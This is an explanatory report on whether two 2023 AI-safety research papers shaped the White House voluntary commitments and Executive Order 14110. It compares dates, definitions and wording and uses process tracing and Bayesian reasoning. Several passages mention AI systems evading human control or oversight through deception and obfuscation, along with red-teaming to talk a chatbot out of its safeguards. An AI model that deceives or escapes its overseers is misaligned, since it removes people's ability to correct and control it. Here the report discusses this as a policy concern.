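# Did the 2023 papers on frontier AI regulation and model evaluation shape the White House voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110?

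## The two papers and the two White House documents

In 2023 the United States government set out what it expected of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The White House announced a list of voluntary commitments by companies on 21 July, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Two groups of researchers had already published papers on the risks of such models. The paper from May argued that developers should test their models for the ability and inclination to do severe harm, and the one from early July argued that governments should regulate the small class of models that might pose such a danger. Several ideas from the papers also appear in the White House documents, sometimes in similar words. Officials may have taken them from the papers, but they may also have drawn on the same earlier texts and conversations as the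 researchers.

### The papers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), here called the evaluation paper, appeared on 24 May 2023 and has 21 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Developers already tested their models for such things as bias and truthfulness. The evaluation paper argued that they should also test whether a model is able to do something that could cause severe harm, and whether it is inclined to use its abilities that way. It closed with recommendations for developers and policymakers, which neither group was obliged to follow.

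*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023; "the regulation paper") was published six weeks later, on 6 July. It considers highly capable models that could threaten public safety and proposes three building blocks for regulating them: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a mechanism to make developers comply. Seven of the white paper's 24 authors were also authors of the evaluation paper. According to a note on the first page, contributions ranged from writing and research to detailed feedback and attendance at a workshop on a draft, and authorship did not imply that a person or their employer endorsed every claim. The paper describes its ideas as "a set of initial proposals" and leaves the exact scope of any rule to others, but it states that much of its discussion applies most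 directly to the United States.

### The commitments and the order

The White House published the eight commitments of 21 July as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test new models inside and outside the company, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The July text names no drafter, so readers cannot tell from its wording alone whether a given phrase came from an official or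 from a company.

The commitments were not legally binding. The text sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's briefing, likewise said that enforceable requirements would take time and that the government might meanwhile use the commitments as a framework for later action.

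*Executive Order 14110* (2023) is much larger. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and covers immigration, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. The section on safety and security contains 27 of the requirements. Most of what the two research papers discuss corresponds to a few pages of that section, so any influence they had was on a small part of the order.

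Biden signed the order, but presidents seldom draft such texts themselves. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, an official usually writes a first draft. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy across the executive branch, then sends it to the interested agencies, which argue over the wording, commonly through three or more drafts. Justice Department lawyers review the draft for legality before it goes to the president. Some important orders have skipped steps, but an order usually has many authors, and an outside idea can enter at several points without attribution.

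An executive order has legal force only where the Constitution or a law passed by Congress gives the president power to act. The president can direct the Secretary of Commerce, who works for him, but has no such general authority over a software company. In 1957 a House committee observed that these orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

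The safety section of Executive Order 14110 imposed obligations on companies indirectly. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing certain powerful models, using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some powers over private industry for national defence. The reporting requirement could extend only as far as that statute allowed. For separate rules on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train AI, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the secretary first had to propose regulations. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

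A later president may generally revoke an executive order. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as NIST, the federal standards agency, confirms in its notice *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

### The technical terms

All four documents deal with models of broad ability, usually called foundation models. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can adapt it to many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. Training starts with predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that help determine its output, so that later predictions are better. Researchers call this self-supervision because the right answers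 come from the text itself and nobody has to label it by hand. The resulting model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code, whereas a system that recommends videos does one job. Developers or their customers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning can give a model abilities that its developer did not find before release.

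Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a whole number together with a scale. For example, 6.25 is 625 × 10⁻². Computers use powers of two instead of ten, and the format lets them handle very large and very small quantities in a fixed amount of memory. One addition or multiplication of such numbers counts as one FLOP.

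The same abbreviation, with "per second" added, measures a machine's speed, and readers easily confuse the two. The Federal Register text uses both, with one figure for models, 10²⁶ operations in total, and another for clusters of computers, 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with that maximum speed would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the total for a model if it ran at its theoretical maximum without a pause. Real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. Regulators are interested in compute because the overall performance of models has tended to improve smoothly as developers use more of it, along with more data and larger models. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies.

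Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. The term comes from "red teams" that play the attacker. A tester might try to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, or see how far it would help with a cyberattack. The order formally defines red-teaming in similar terms and adds that it often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Red-teaming overlaps with "evaluation", which covers any systematic measurement of a model's properties. In the commitments, red-teaming is one kind of evaluation among others. Shevlane and colleagues likewise treated it as one of several things that outside researchers might do with access to a model, so a promise to red-team is not necessarily a promise to do everything their paper recommended.

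Developing a model means designing it, training it and preparing it for use. Deploying it means making it available to others, either inside a product or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Months can pass between the end of training and deployment, and the two stages carry different risks. Thieves can steal a model that its developer has never released, and a model may already have a dangerous ability while it is still being trained. Both papers therefore called for checks during development as well as before release. In the White House voluntary commitments, the companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", so that promise was tied to release. The executive order, by contrast, called for reports on training that was in progress or only planned, so it could cover a model long before customers had access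 to it.

### The order of events

OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 belongs in the chronology because much of what followed was compared with it. The White House commitments on particular models applied only to new models that surpassed those already released, and the White House text lists GPT-4 first among the released models.

| Date | Event | Distance from the regulation paper |
|---|---|---|
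| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 3 to 4 months before |
| 24 May 2023 | The evaluation paper appears | 43 days before |
| 6 July 2023 | The regulation paper appears (first version) | – |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces the commitments of seven companies | 15 days after |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join | 68 days after |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 116 days after |
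| 7 November 2023 | The regulation paper's fourth version appears | 124 days after |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | 564 days after |

The regulation paper came out only 15 days before the commitments, which left very little time for it to change a text on which seven companies and the White House had to agree. The time available was probably even shorter. The White House fact sheet of 21 July, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), reports that the administration had already consulted 20 other governments on the commitments, and that consultation probably did not start and finish within a fortnight. If the regulation paper affected the July text, it most likely did so through its authors or through a draft. The evaluation paper had been public for 58 days by then, so it had more time to influence the text.

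Nearly four months passed between the regulation paper and the order, long enough for officials to read, debate and borrow from the paper. But according to AGORA's copy of the July fact sheet, the administration was "currently developing an executive order", so work on the order had begun no later than 15 days after the regulation paper came out. The timing is compatible with influence on the order but does little to establish it.

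The fourth version of the regulation paper came out eight days after Biden signed the order, so a passage that first appeared there cannot have been a published source for the order. If such a passage resembles the order, it could have been based on the order instead. Comparisons with the White House documents therefore have to use the first version wherever the versions differ.

The evidence on whether the two papers shaped the commitments and the order consists of four ideas that the papers share with one or both White House documents: the definition of the models covered, the duty to test those models, the compute threshold, and the duty to report to the government or the public. The threshold can only be evidence of influence on the order, because the commitments contain no compute figure and define their scope by comparison with models already on the market.

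## What it means for a paper to shape a policy

A paper influences a policy when something in the paper, such as a phrase, an idea or a way of seeing the problem, reaches the people who write the policy and changes what they write. Both research papers came out before the White House documents, and the texts share four ideas. Earlier publication and shared ideas are much easier to show than influence, and both can occur without it. A paper can also influence a policy that doesn't resemble it, for instance if the paper's critics persuade officials to drop an idea they had planned to adopt.

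Political scientists approach such questions with process tracing, a method for judging causes within a single case. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, wrote that the method can help establish that an earlier event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. Nobody doubts that the papers appeared or that Biden signed the order, so only the causal link is in dispute.

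### The counterfactual question

Claiming that a paper changed a policy means comparing the actual policy with a hypothetical one written without the paper. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) described such reasoning as trying to "predict" how history would have gone if a few elements had changed, such as how the 1930s might have unfolded had Hitler died in 1932. He pointed out that every such prediction rests on a theory, often one that the analyst has never stated. For example, an analyst who thinks that officials get their ideas from company experts will predict much the same executive order without the regulation paper, while one who thinks that hurried drafters use ready-made text will predict a different order.

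The answer also depends on whether the comparison removes only the paper or its authors too. If the regulation paper had never appeared, its 24 authors would still have held the same views and known the same officials. Removing them as well is a much bigger change, and it measures the group's whole influence, of which the paper's is only part.

Whether a paper shaped a policy also depends on which outcome is meant. The White House was already developing an order in July 2023, so it would very probably have issued one without the regulation paper, but one of the order's definitions might have read differently.

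Copying also leaves open whether the policy would have been the same without the paper. For example, an official might copy a sentence from a paper while a colleague has an earlier report with the same sentence on her desk. The policy would probably have contained that sentence even if the paper had never been written.

### The kinds of influence

A paper's influence is most visible when policymakers copy its words, because anyone can compare the two texts. Perhaps more often, they borrow an idea and put it in other words. Redrafting may well also remove borrowed wording but keep the idea. The reader can then compare only the ideas, and two people are more likely to arrive separately at the same idea than at the same wording.

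An idea can also reach government through a paper's author, whom officials may hire or ask for advice. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) uses the term "interface scientists" for researchers who work with government and bring it evidence. In such cases, the paper may only have brought its author to the government's attention, or it may have given her a worked-out proposal to present.

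Officials can cite a paper to support something they have already decided. The sociologist Carol Weiss described several such uses in a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Once politicians have taken sides, the side that the research supports uses it as ammunition. An agency may also associate itself with well-known researchers for the prestige. These uses don't change the decision, although a good citation might help it survive opposition.

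Weiss thought that most social research affects policy less directly, through what she called enlightenment. Concepts from research spread through the informed public and change how people think about an issue. In an earlier article, which Carrie Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions "than to orient themselves to problems". An official who had thought of AI risk mainly as bias in hiring software might read the evaluation paper and begin to think of a general-purpose model as something to test for dangerous abilities. The paper could then influence a policy the official drafted, even if the two had no sentences in common.

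Weiss doubted that officials often use research more directly. She argued that a study can settle a decision only if officials face a well-defined choice that depends at least partly on information, and if the findings are clear, arrive before officials decide, and do not offend strong political interests. She found that this happens occasionally, mostly with narrow, low-level decisions, and that most studies "come and go without leaving any discernible mark". By that standard, a research paper is more likely to have supplied a definition or a number in Executive Order 14110 than to have prompted the decision to regulate.

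Enlightenment is the hardest kind of influence to test, because almost any policy on the same subject would be consistent with it. Weiss herself described a rival account in which research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time. On this account, the researchers and officials were among the many people thinking about the dangers of large models after the release of GPT-4.

### Tests that a claim of influence can pass or fail

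Van Evera sorted tests of an explanation into four kinds, by whether the prediction being tested is certain, unique, both or neither. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the explanation is right, and unique if it follows from no other known explanation. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) added how each result affects rival explanations. The examples in the last column apply the tests to a paper and a policy.

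| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | It stays in contention, and rivals are somewhat weaker | It is out | Could the drafters have seen the text in time? |
| Smoking gun | It has strong support, and rivals are much weaker | It is somewhat weaker | Does a drafter testify to using the paper? |
| Straw in the wind | It is slightly more plausible | It is slightly less plausible | Did an author meet officials that summer? |
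| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed, and rivals are out | It is out | Does a complete set of drafts show where the passage came from? |

Van Evera's example of a hoop test was whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but many innocent people were in the state too. Publication dates provide the same kind of test. The claim that the papers influenced the order passes, but so would the same claim about hundreds of other texts on AI. The claim that the regulation paper influenced the July commitments passes only narrowly.

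Testimony from a drafter of the policy would come close to proof, if the drafter had no reason to flatter the authors. An unusual phrase that appears in both the paper and the policy would also be strong evidence. A shared mistake would be even stronger evidence, because two people seldom make the same odd mistake independently.

The strength of such evidence depends on what else the investigator knows. Collier illustrated this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a knife. The knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant harm if the reader knows that no trainer would normally carry one like it, but only a straw in the wind if the reader thinks carrying it is a little unusual. Similarly, a phrase shared by a paper and a policy is stronger evidence of influence if few others were using it in 2023.

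Historians have had the same difficulty with apparent smoking guns. One school argued that a meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders in December 1912 revealed a plot to start a major war. Critics replied, as Van Evera recounts, that the Kaiser often said bellicose things he did not mean. The more plausible that explanation is, the weaker the meeting is as evidence of a plot.

In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) warned against taking the four categories too literally. He withdrew as misleading his earlier claims that passing a hoop test was "necessary" for an explanation and that passing a smoking-gun test was "sufficient". Some evidence is always out of reach, and the available evidence may contain errors, so no test can make an explanation certain or rule it out completely.

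### What a missing citation is worth

The lack of a citation to a paper counts against borrowing only to the extent that officials who borrowed from the paper would have cited it. Van Evera discussed a similar argument about the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians blame the war on a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines, and others object that no diary, letter or archive mentions one. That objection depends on the assumption that conspirators would have left a record.

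Executive orders normally cite statutes and earlier orders, and rarely research papers, so the absence of a citation is little evidence of what the drafters had read. Citations are more informative in some other policy documents. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) traced 5,351 references in state guidance for schools, including 61 citations of other states, as possible signs that ideas had spread between states. The White House documents contain no comparable references to trace.

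Policy documents cite only a small share of published research. A sample policy brief in *Sci2Pol* (2025) reports figures from a study that matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 with Overton, a database of policy documents. Policy documents had cited only 3.9% of the publications, and only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. Citations also come slowly. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. The order came five months after the evaluation paper, which is very little time compared with the years over which these citations accumulated.

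A citation is some evidence that a paper was used. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) found that citation measures from the database of the same name correlated with peer reviewers' assessments of impact in some disciplines. Adie works for Overton, so he has an interest in the result, but the claim is modest.

*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines AI in particular, using nearly 10,000 policy documents and more than 1.6 million links from them to research articles. It distinguishes direct from indirect influence and finds that indirect influence is important, with intergovernmental organisations often passing research on to other policymakers. A government can therefore take up an idea from a research paper through someone else's report, without citing the paper or knowing of it.

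### The common source

Van Evera distinguished the case in which A causes B from the case in which C causes both, so that A and B go together although neither affects the other. Here A is a research paper, B is a White House document, and C is a common source, such as an earlier text, a person or a discussion that both drew on. A reader who compares only the paper and the policy cannot detect a common source, however closely the two match, and will credit the paper.

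To check whether a common source, C, explains a similarity between a paper and a policy, researchers can identify the candidates for C and look for places where the paper differs from them. If the policy includes a definition that the paper changed or a condition that it added, the common source cannot explain that detail. If the policy follows the earlier text instead, the paper probably was not the drafters' source for that passage.

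Officials may also have influenced the papers. Officials talk to researchers while working on a policy, and a researcher may write up an idea she first heard from an official. The paper would still come out first, because papers take less time to clear than executive orders.

A paper may still have influenced a policy when both drew on the same earlier text. Bennett compares this kind of case to a sneeze, which may come from an allergy, a cold, bright light or several of these together. An official may have read both the earlier text and the paper, or may have learned of the earlier text from the paper. In the second case, the paper influenced the policy by passing on an idea that first appeared elsewhere.

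### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a common source can weaken the evidence that a policy borrowed from a paper. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about the 2023 documents. An investigator starts with a 30% belief that the policy borrowed from the paper, then finds an unusual phrase in both. She judges that the phrase had a 60% chance of appearing in the policy if its drafters had borrowed from the paper, and a 10% chance if they had not.

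Imagine 100 policies in this position. Thirty borrowed from the paper, and 18 of those contain the phrase. Seventy did not borrow, and 7 of those contain it anyway. The phrase therefore occurs in 25 policies, of which 18 borrowed:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Her estimate rises from 30% to 72% because of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. Here it is 60/10, or 6. She might then discover that an earlier report, widely read in government, had already used the phrase. A drafter who never saw the paper could easily have picked it up from that report, so the 10% would be too low.

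| Chance of the phrase without borrowing | Likelihood ratio | Belief in borrowing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 72% |
| 30% | 2 | 46% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 60% | 1 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 24% |

At 60%, the phrase is equally likely whether or not the drafters borrowed from the paper, so finding it doesn't change her estimate. At 80%, finding the phrase counts against borrowing. That could happen if the paper used the phrase only in passing while the earlier report used it throughout, because drafters relying on the report would then be more likely to repeat it. Bennett noted that evidence that fits an explanation can still weaken it by fitting a rival better.

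Several shared phrases are not necessarily stronger evidence than one. With the original figures, a second, independent phrase of the same strength would raise her belief from 72% to 94%. But if both phrases appear in the same earlier report, a drafter who used that report could have taken both from it, so the second phrase adds little. Likewise, the four ideas that the 2023 papers share with the White House documents count as four pieces of evidence only if they did not reach the papers' writers and the White House drafters as a set.

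Some methodologists object that putting numbers on such judgements gives a false sense of precision. Bennett replied that anyone who draws a conclusion from the evidence is already making these assumptions, and that stating them as numbers lets other people inspect them. Numbers also make it possible to check whether the judgements are consistent. An investigator who starts at 30% and ends at 95% must believe the evidence was about 44 times as likely with borrowing as without it, which would be hard to defend for a phrase already in circulation.

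## Which models are covered: "frontier AI" and "dual-use foundation model"

The regulation paper and the executive order define the AI models they cover by the danger those models could pose, whereas the evaluation paper and the voluntary commitments compare them with the best existing models. The order also contains a phrase almost identical to one in the regulation paper.

### The four definitions

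Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They were concerned with significant physical harm or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. They wrote that it was unclear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, so they gave four examples: letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, giving attackers unprecedented abilities in cyberspace, and evading human control.

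"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, rather than those that do, because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. If the rules covered only models already known to be dangerous, developers would have no duty to run the tests that might reveal the danger. Nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, so the paper advises regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models might be.

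The definition leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. Someone who builds a model to find toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens intends the harm or at least foresees it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing laws should already cover such a person, and that this intent or foresight makes it easier to assign liability. The developer of a general-purpose model may create a dangerous ability without trying to.

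Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier "loosely", by two conditions. A frontier model is close to, or beyond, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it differs from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities and behaviours. They included the first condition because a model that can do more things offers more ways to cause harm, and the second because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well.

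The July commitments about particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the released models that a new one would have to surpass.

The order has the longest definition. Section 3(k) in the Federal Register text defines a dual-use foundation model by its training, minimum size, wide range of uses and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. The model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are essentially its weights.

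| | Regulation paper | Evaluation paper | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Frontier AI model | Frontier model | None, only a scope clause | Dual-use foundation model |
| Kind of model | Foundation model | General-purpose model | Generative model | Model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision |
| Range of uses | Wide range of tasks | Wide, since the model is general-purpose | Not specified | Wide range of contexts |
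| Size | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Level of ability | Highly capable | Near or above the average of the most capable models | Above the industry frontier | High performance at dangerous tasks |
| Novelty | Not required | Different in scale, design or mix of abilities | More powerful than released models | Not required |
| Danger | Severe risk to public safety | Not a condition | Not a condition | Serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety |
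| Proof of danger | A possibility is enough | Not needed | Not needed | The model has the ability, or someone could easily give it the ability |
| Examples of danger | Weapons, disinformation, cyberattack, evading control | None in the definition | None in the scope clause | Weapons, cyberattack, evading control |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A model with safeguards still counts |

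In the regulation paper, "could" expresses uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous, while in the order it refers to what someone could turn the model into. Suppose a developer finished training a large model yesterday and nobody has tested it. The paper's definition covers the model if there is good reason to think it might be dangerous. Under the order, the model's status depends on what someone could turn it into, which nobody knows yet. The paper also uses the order's sense in a footnote, which counts a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field. Unlike the footnote, the order requires that the modification be easy.

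In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues advised that developers should be able to tell whether a rule covers a planned model before building it. They therefore suggested that regulators look at the training process, such as the data and compute, instead of the finished model's performance. The order's definition depends mainly on performance, which developers can measure only after training, although the duty to report depends on an interim compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues also questioned whether the idea of a foundation model is precise enough for regulation. They considered calling training data "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a huge collection of web pages but not weather records, but this did not satisfy them either. The order's drafters kept the word "broad" and added a parameter count, so if they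 read the appendix, they took little of its advice on definitions.

### Matching words

Most of the order's definition has at least one possible source other than the regulation paper. The order and the paper both describe models trained on "broad data" and say that the training "generally" uses self-supervision, but Anderljung and colleagues were quoting an earlier definition, from a report on foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. An official could have taken the words from that report without seeing the paper, so this match is weak evidence of the paper's influence.

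The order refers to risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", wording taken from the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Federal Register text cites that definition two entries earlier. Lawyers drafting orders have good reason to reuse statutory language, because agencies already work with it. The order's parameter count has no equivalent in either research paper's definitions or in the commitments.

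The three dangers listed at the end of the order's definition are closer to the regulation paper. The paper's fourth example is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's third danger is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The drafters turned the verb into a noun, added "or oversight" and changed "and" to "or". These are ordinary legal edits, and the last two widen the clause. Both versions name the same two methods in the same sequence, and both introduce them with the slightly awkward "through means of", where most people would write "by means of" or just "through". The paper's first version, of 6 July, already contained the phrase, so the paper cannot have copied it from the finished order.

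Many people had the same worry in 2023 but usually worded it differently. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned "a misaligned AI system evading human oversight", a phrase that shares the word "oversight" with the order but includes neither deception nor obfuscation. *AI Deception*, an August 2023 survey, warned that deceptive systems would be more likely to "escape the control of human operators". *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, also described systems using deception to escape human control. The idea was common, so the order's drafters did not need the regulation paper to think of it, but these texts do not explain the wording. A bill, a company's submission to an agency or the safety documentation for GPT-4 might explain it as a common source, if one of them used the same phrase before July.

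The weapons item looks like a mixture. In the regulation paper the example is "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons". The July commitments ask companies to consider whether a model might "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The order combines elements of both:

| Element of the order's weapons item | Regulation paper's example | July commitments |
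|---|---|---|
| Lower barriers to entry | No | Yes |
| Non-experts | Yes | No |
| Design | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesize | Yes | No |
| Acquire or use | No | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No |

Officials would naturally have started from the commitments, which were the White House's own text and three months old. The paper's influence would then be needed to explain only "non-experts" and "synthesize". Both words are common in discussions of biological weapons, so a drafter could have added them without the paper. On its own, the weapons item would be weak evidence of the paper's influence, but it is consistent with the match on human control.

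The wording of the cyber item is even less distinctive. The order refers to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", meaning the use of software to find flaws in other software and break in through them. A footnote in the regulation paper has the very similar phrase "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation". But the White House commitments also put "vulnerability discovery" next to "exploitation", and security specialists use both terms routinely. The order's other cyber phrase, "offensive cyber operations", appears in the introduction to the evaluation paper but is standard military vocabulary.

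The order's three dangers do not include disinformation, which is one of the paper's examples. The drafters were aware of the subject, since the order's opening paragraph lists disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use. They may have thought it belonged with fraud and discrimination rather than weapons, or they may have wanted to avoid regulating software for its effect on political speech. The paper's other three examples appear in the same sequence in the order (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control), though that sequence is a fairly obvious one.

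The three dangers may also have come from a comment that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sent to the White House science office two weeks after the paper came out. CNAS (2023) urged the government to focus on "highly capable, general-purpose foundation models" and named three areas of national security risk: "dual-use science, cyber operations, and deception/persuasion operations". The first two are similar to the order's weapons and cyber items. The third concerns deceiving and persuading people, so it is closer to the paper's disinformation example than to a model that escapes its operators. The comment could help explain why the order calls these models "dual-use foundation models", but it does not explain the order's phrase about human control.

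British officials plainly copied text from three of the regulation paper's authors in the same year. On 10 July 2023 the three published a blog post with a slightly reworded definition of frontier AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, a history of the term, noticed that a British government announcement in September "reflects" the definition in that post. The two share a run of 20 words. By comparison, the longest run that the American order shares with the regulation paper's example is four words, "through means of deception". This is weaker evidence of copying, but it is hard to see how two groups of writers would arrive at that phrase separately. The order's third danger more likely than not came from the regulation paper, a draft of it or one of its authors.

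That would be a real influence on a small part of the definition. The three dangers follow the words "such as", so they are examples, and a model could meet the definition by posing some other serious risk. If the drafters had left out the third danger, the general words about security and public safety would have stayed. But listing it settled that a model that evades its operators belonged in the same category as one that helps people make weapons, which an official might otherwise have doubted.

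### Definitions by comparison with other models

"Frontier AI Regulation" notes that some of its authors disagreed with its main definition. They wanted to define frontier AI as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example any model that uses more training compute than systems already deployed. The advantage, Anderljung and colleagues explained, is that nobody has to estimate a model's danger before deciding whether the rules apply to it. The July commitments resemble this minority definition and the October order resembles the main one, but the case that the White House adopted the minority definition in July is weak.

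The paper's appendix and the commitments both compare new models with existing ones, but they use different baselines. In one option in the appendix, regulators would compare a new model with the most capable broad models that had been shown not to be dangerous, so the baseline would rise only with evidence of safety. The commitments use a list of released models, and no one had to show that those were safe. If the baseline moves with the industry, a company that releases a dangerous model raises the level at which its competitors' promises begin to apply.

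It is also unclear whether the baseline moves. Suppose one company releases a model well above GPT-4, and a competitor then releases one that falls between the two. The competitor's model is in scope if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the date of release. The evaluation paper's definition avoids this problem because it includes models close to the best existing ones as well as those beyond them. The commitments do not have that feature.

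Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the evaluation paper that measuring "average capabilities" would require many judgements about which tests to include and how much weight to give each. The phrase "overall more powerful" in the voluntary commitments has the same problem. If a new model writes better code than GPT-4 but is worse at translation, the commitments give no way to decide whether it is in scope.

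The companies had an obvious interest in a comparative definition, because it exempted the products they were already selling. On 26 July, five days after the commitments, four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. It also defined frontier models comparatively, as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (quoted by Nerlich). The simplest explanation is that the July clause came from the companies, or from negotiations with them, and that the writers who preferred a comparative definition were familiar with the same usage.

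The commitments also use the word "frontier" in a way that doesn't fit the regulation paper's definition. In the eighth commitment, the companies promise to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. Under the paper's definition, they would be promising to deploy systems that could severely threaten public safety, so the drafters evidently meant "the most advanced", as most people did.

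When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the clause to cover models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company making the promise (*Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). Few of the newcomers were competing to surpass GPT-4, so the July wording might have required very little of some of them. The new clause moved further from both papers, because it could cover a slight improvement on a company's modest model, even if the result was far behind the frontier and posed no special danger.

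### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on dangerous models with narrow abilities, capable models already on the market, and small models that are easy to adapt. The last two cases in the table are hypothetical.

| Model | Regulation paper | Evaluation paper | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow model that designs toxins | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 in mid-2023 | Probably not | Yes | No | Uncertain |
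| A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for biology | Possibly | No | No | No |
| An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, about as capable as GPT-4 | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes, if someone could easily make it good at a dangerous task |

Anderljung and colleagues described a real experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. None of the four definitions covers this system, because it does only one thing. All four texts are about models of broad ability, so the fact that they all exclude it is not much evidence that one influenced another. The order's reporting section did set a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that would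 not have covered a system trained on toxic chemicals either.

GPT-4 is a more useful example of how the definitions differ. It was among the most capable models of its time and differed from its predecessors, so it meets the evaluation paper's conditions. The July commitments exclude it by name, so DWT read them as applying only to the next generation of generative models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition, and noted that developers had tested for some of those capabilities. The order is harder to apply because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count and people disagreed about how much the model could help with a dangerous task.

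The order departs furthest from *Frontier AI Regulation* in its treatment of small biology models. If someone trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters further on biological data until it gave useful help with a pathogen, the paper's footnote on fine-tuning would cover it, provided the original model was "highly capable". But *Frontier AI Regulation* also suggested a blanket exemption for models trained with less than about 10²⁶ operations, to spare small and academic developers, and this model would almost certainly qualify. The order would not cover the model, however dangerous it was, because it has too few parameters.

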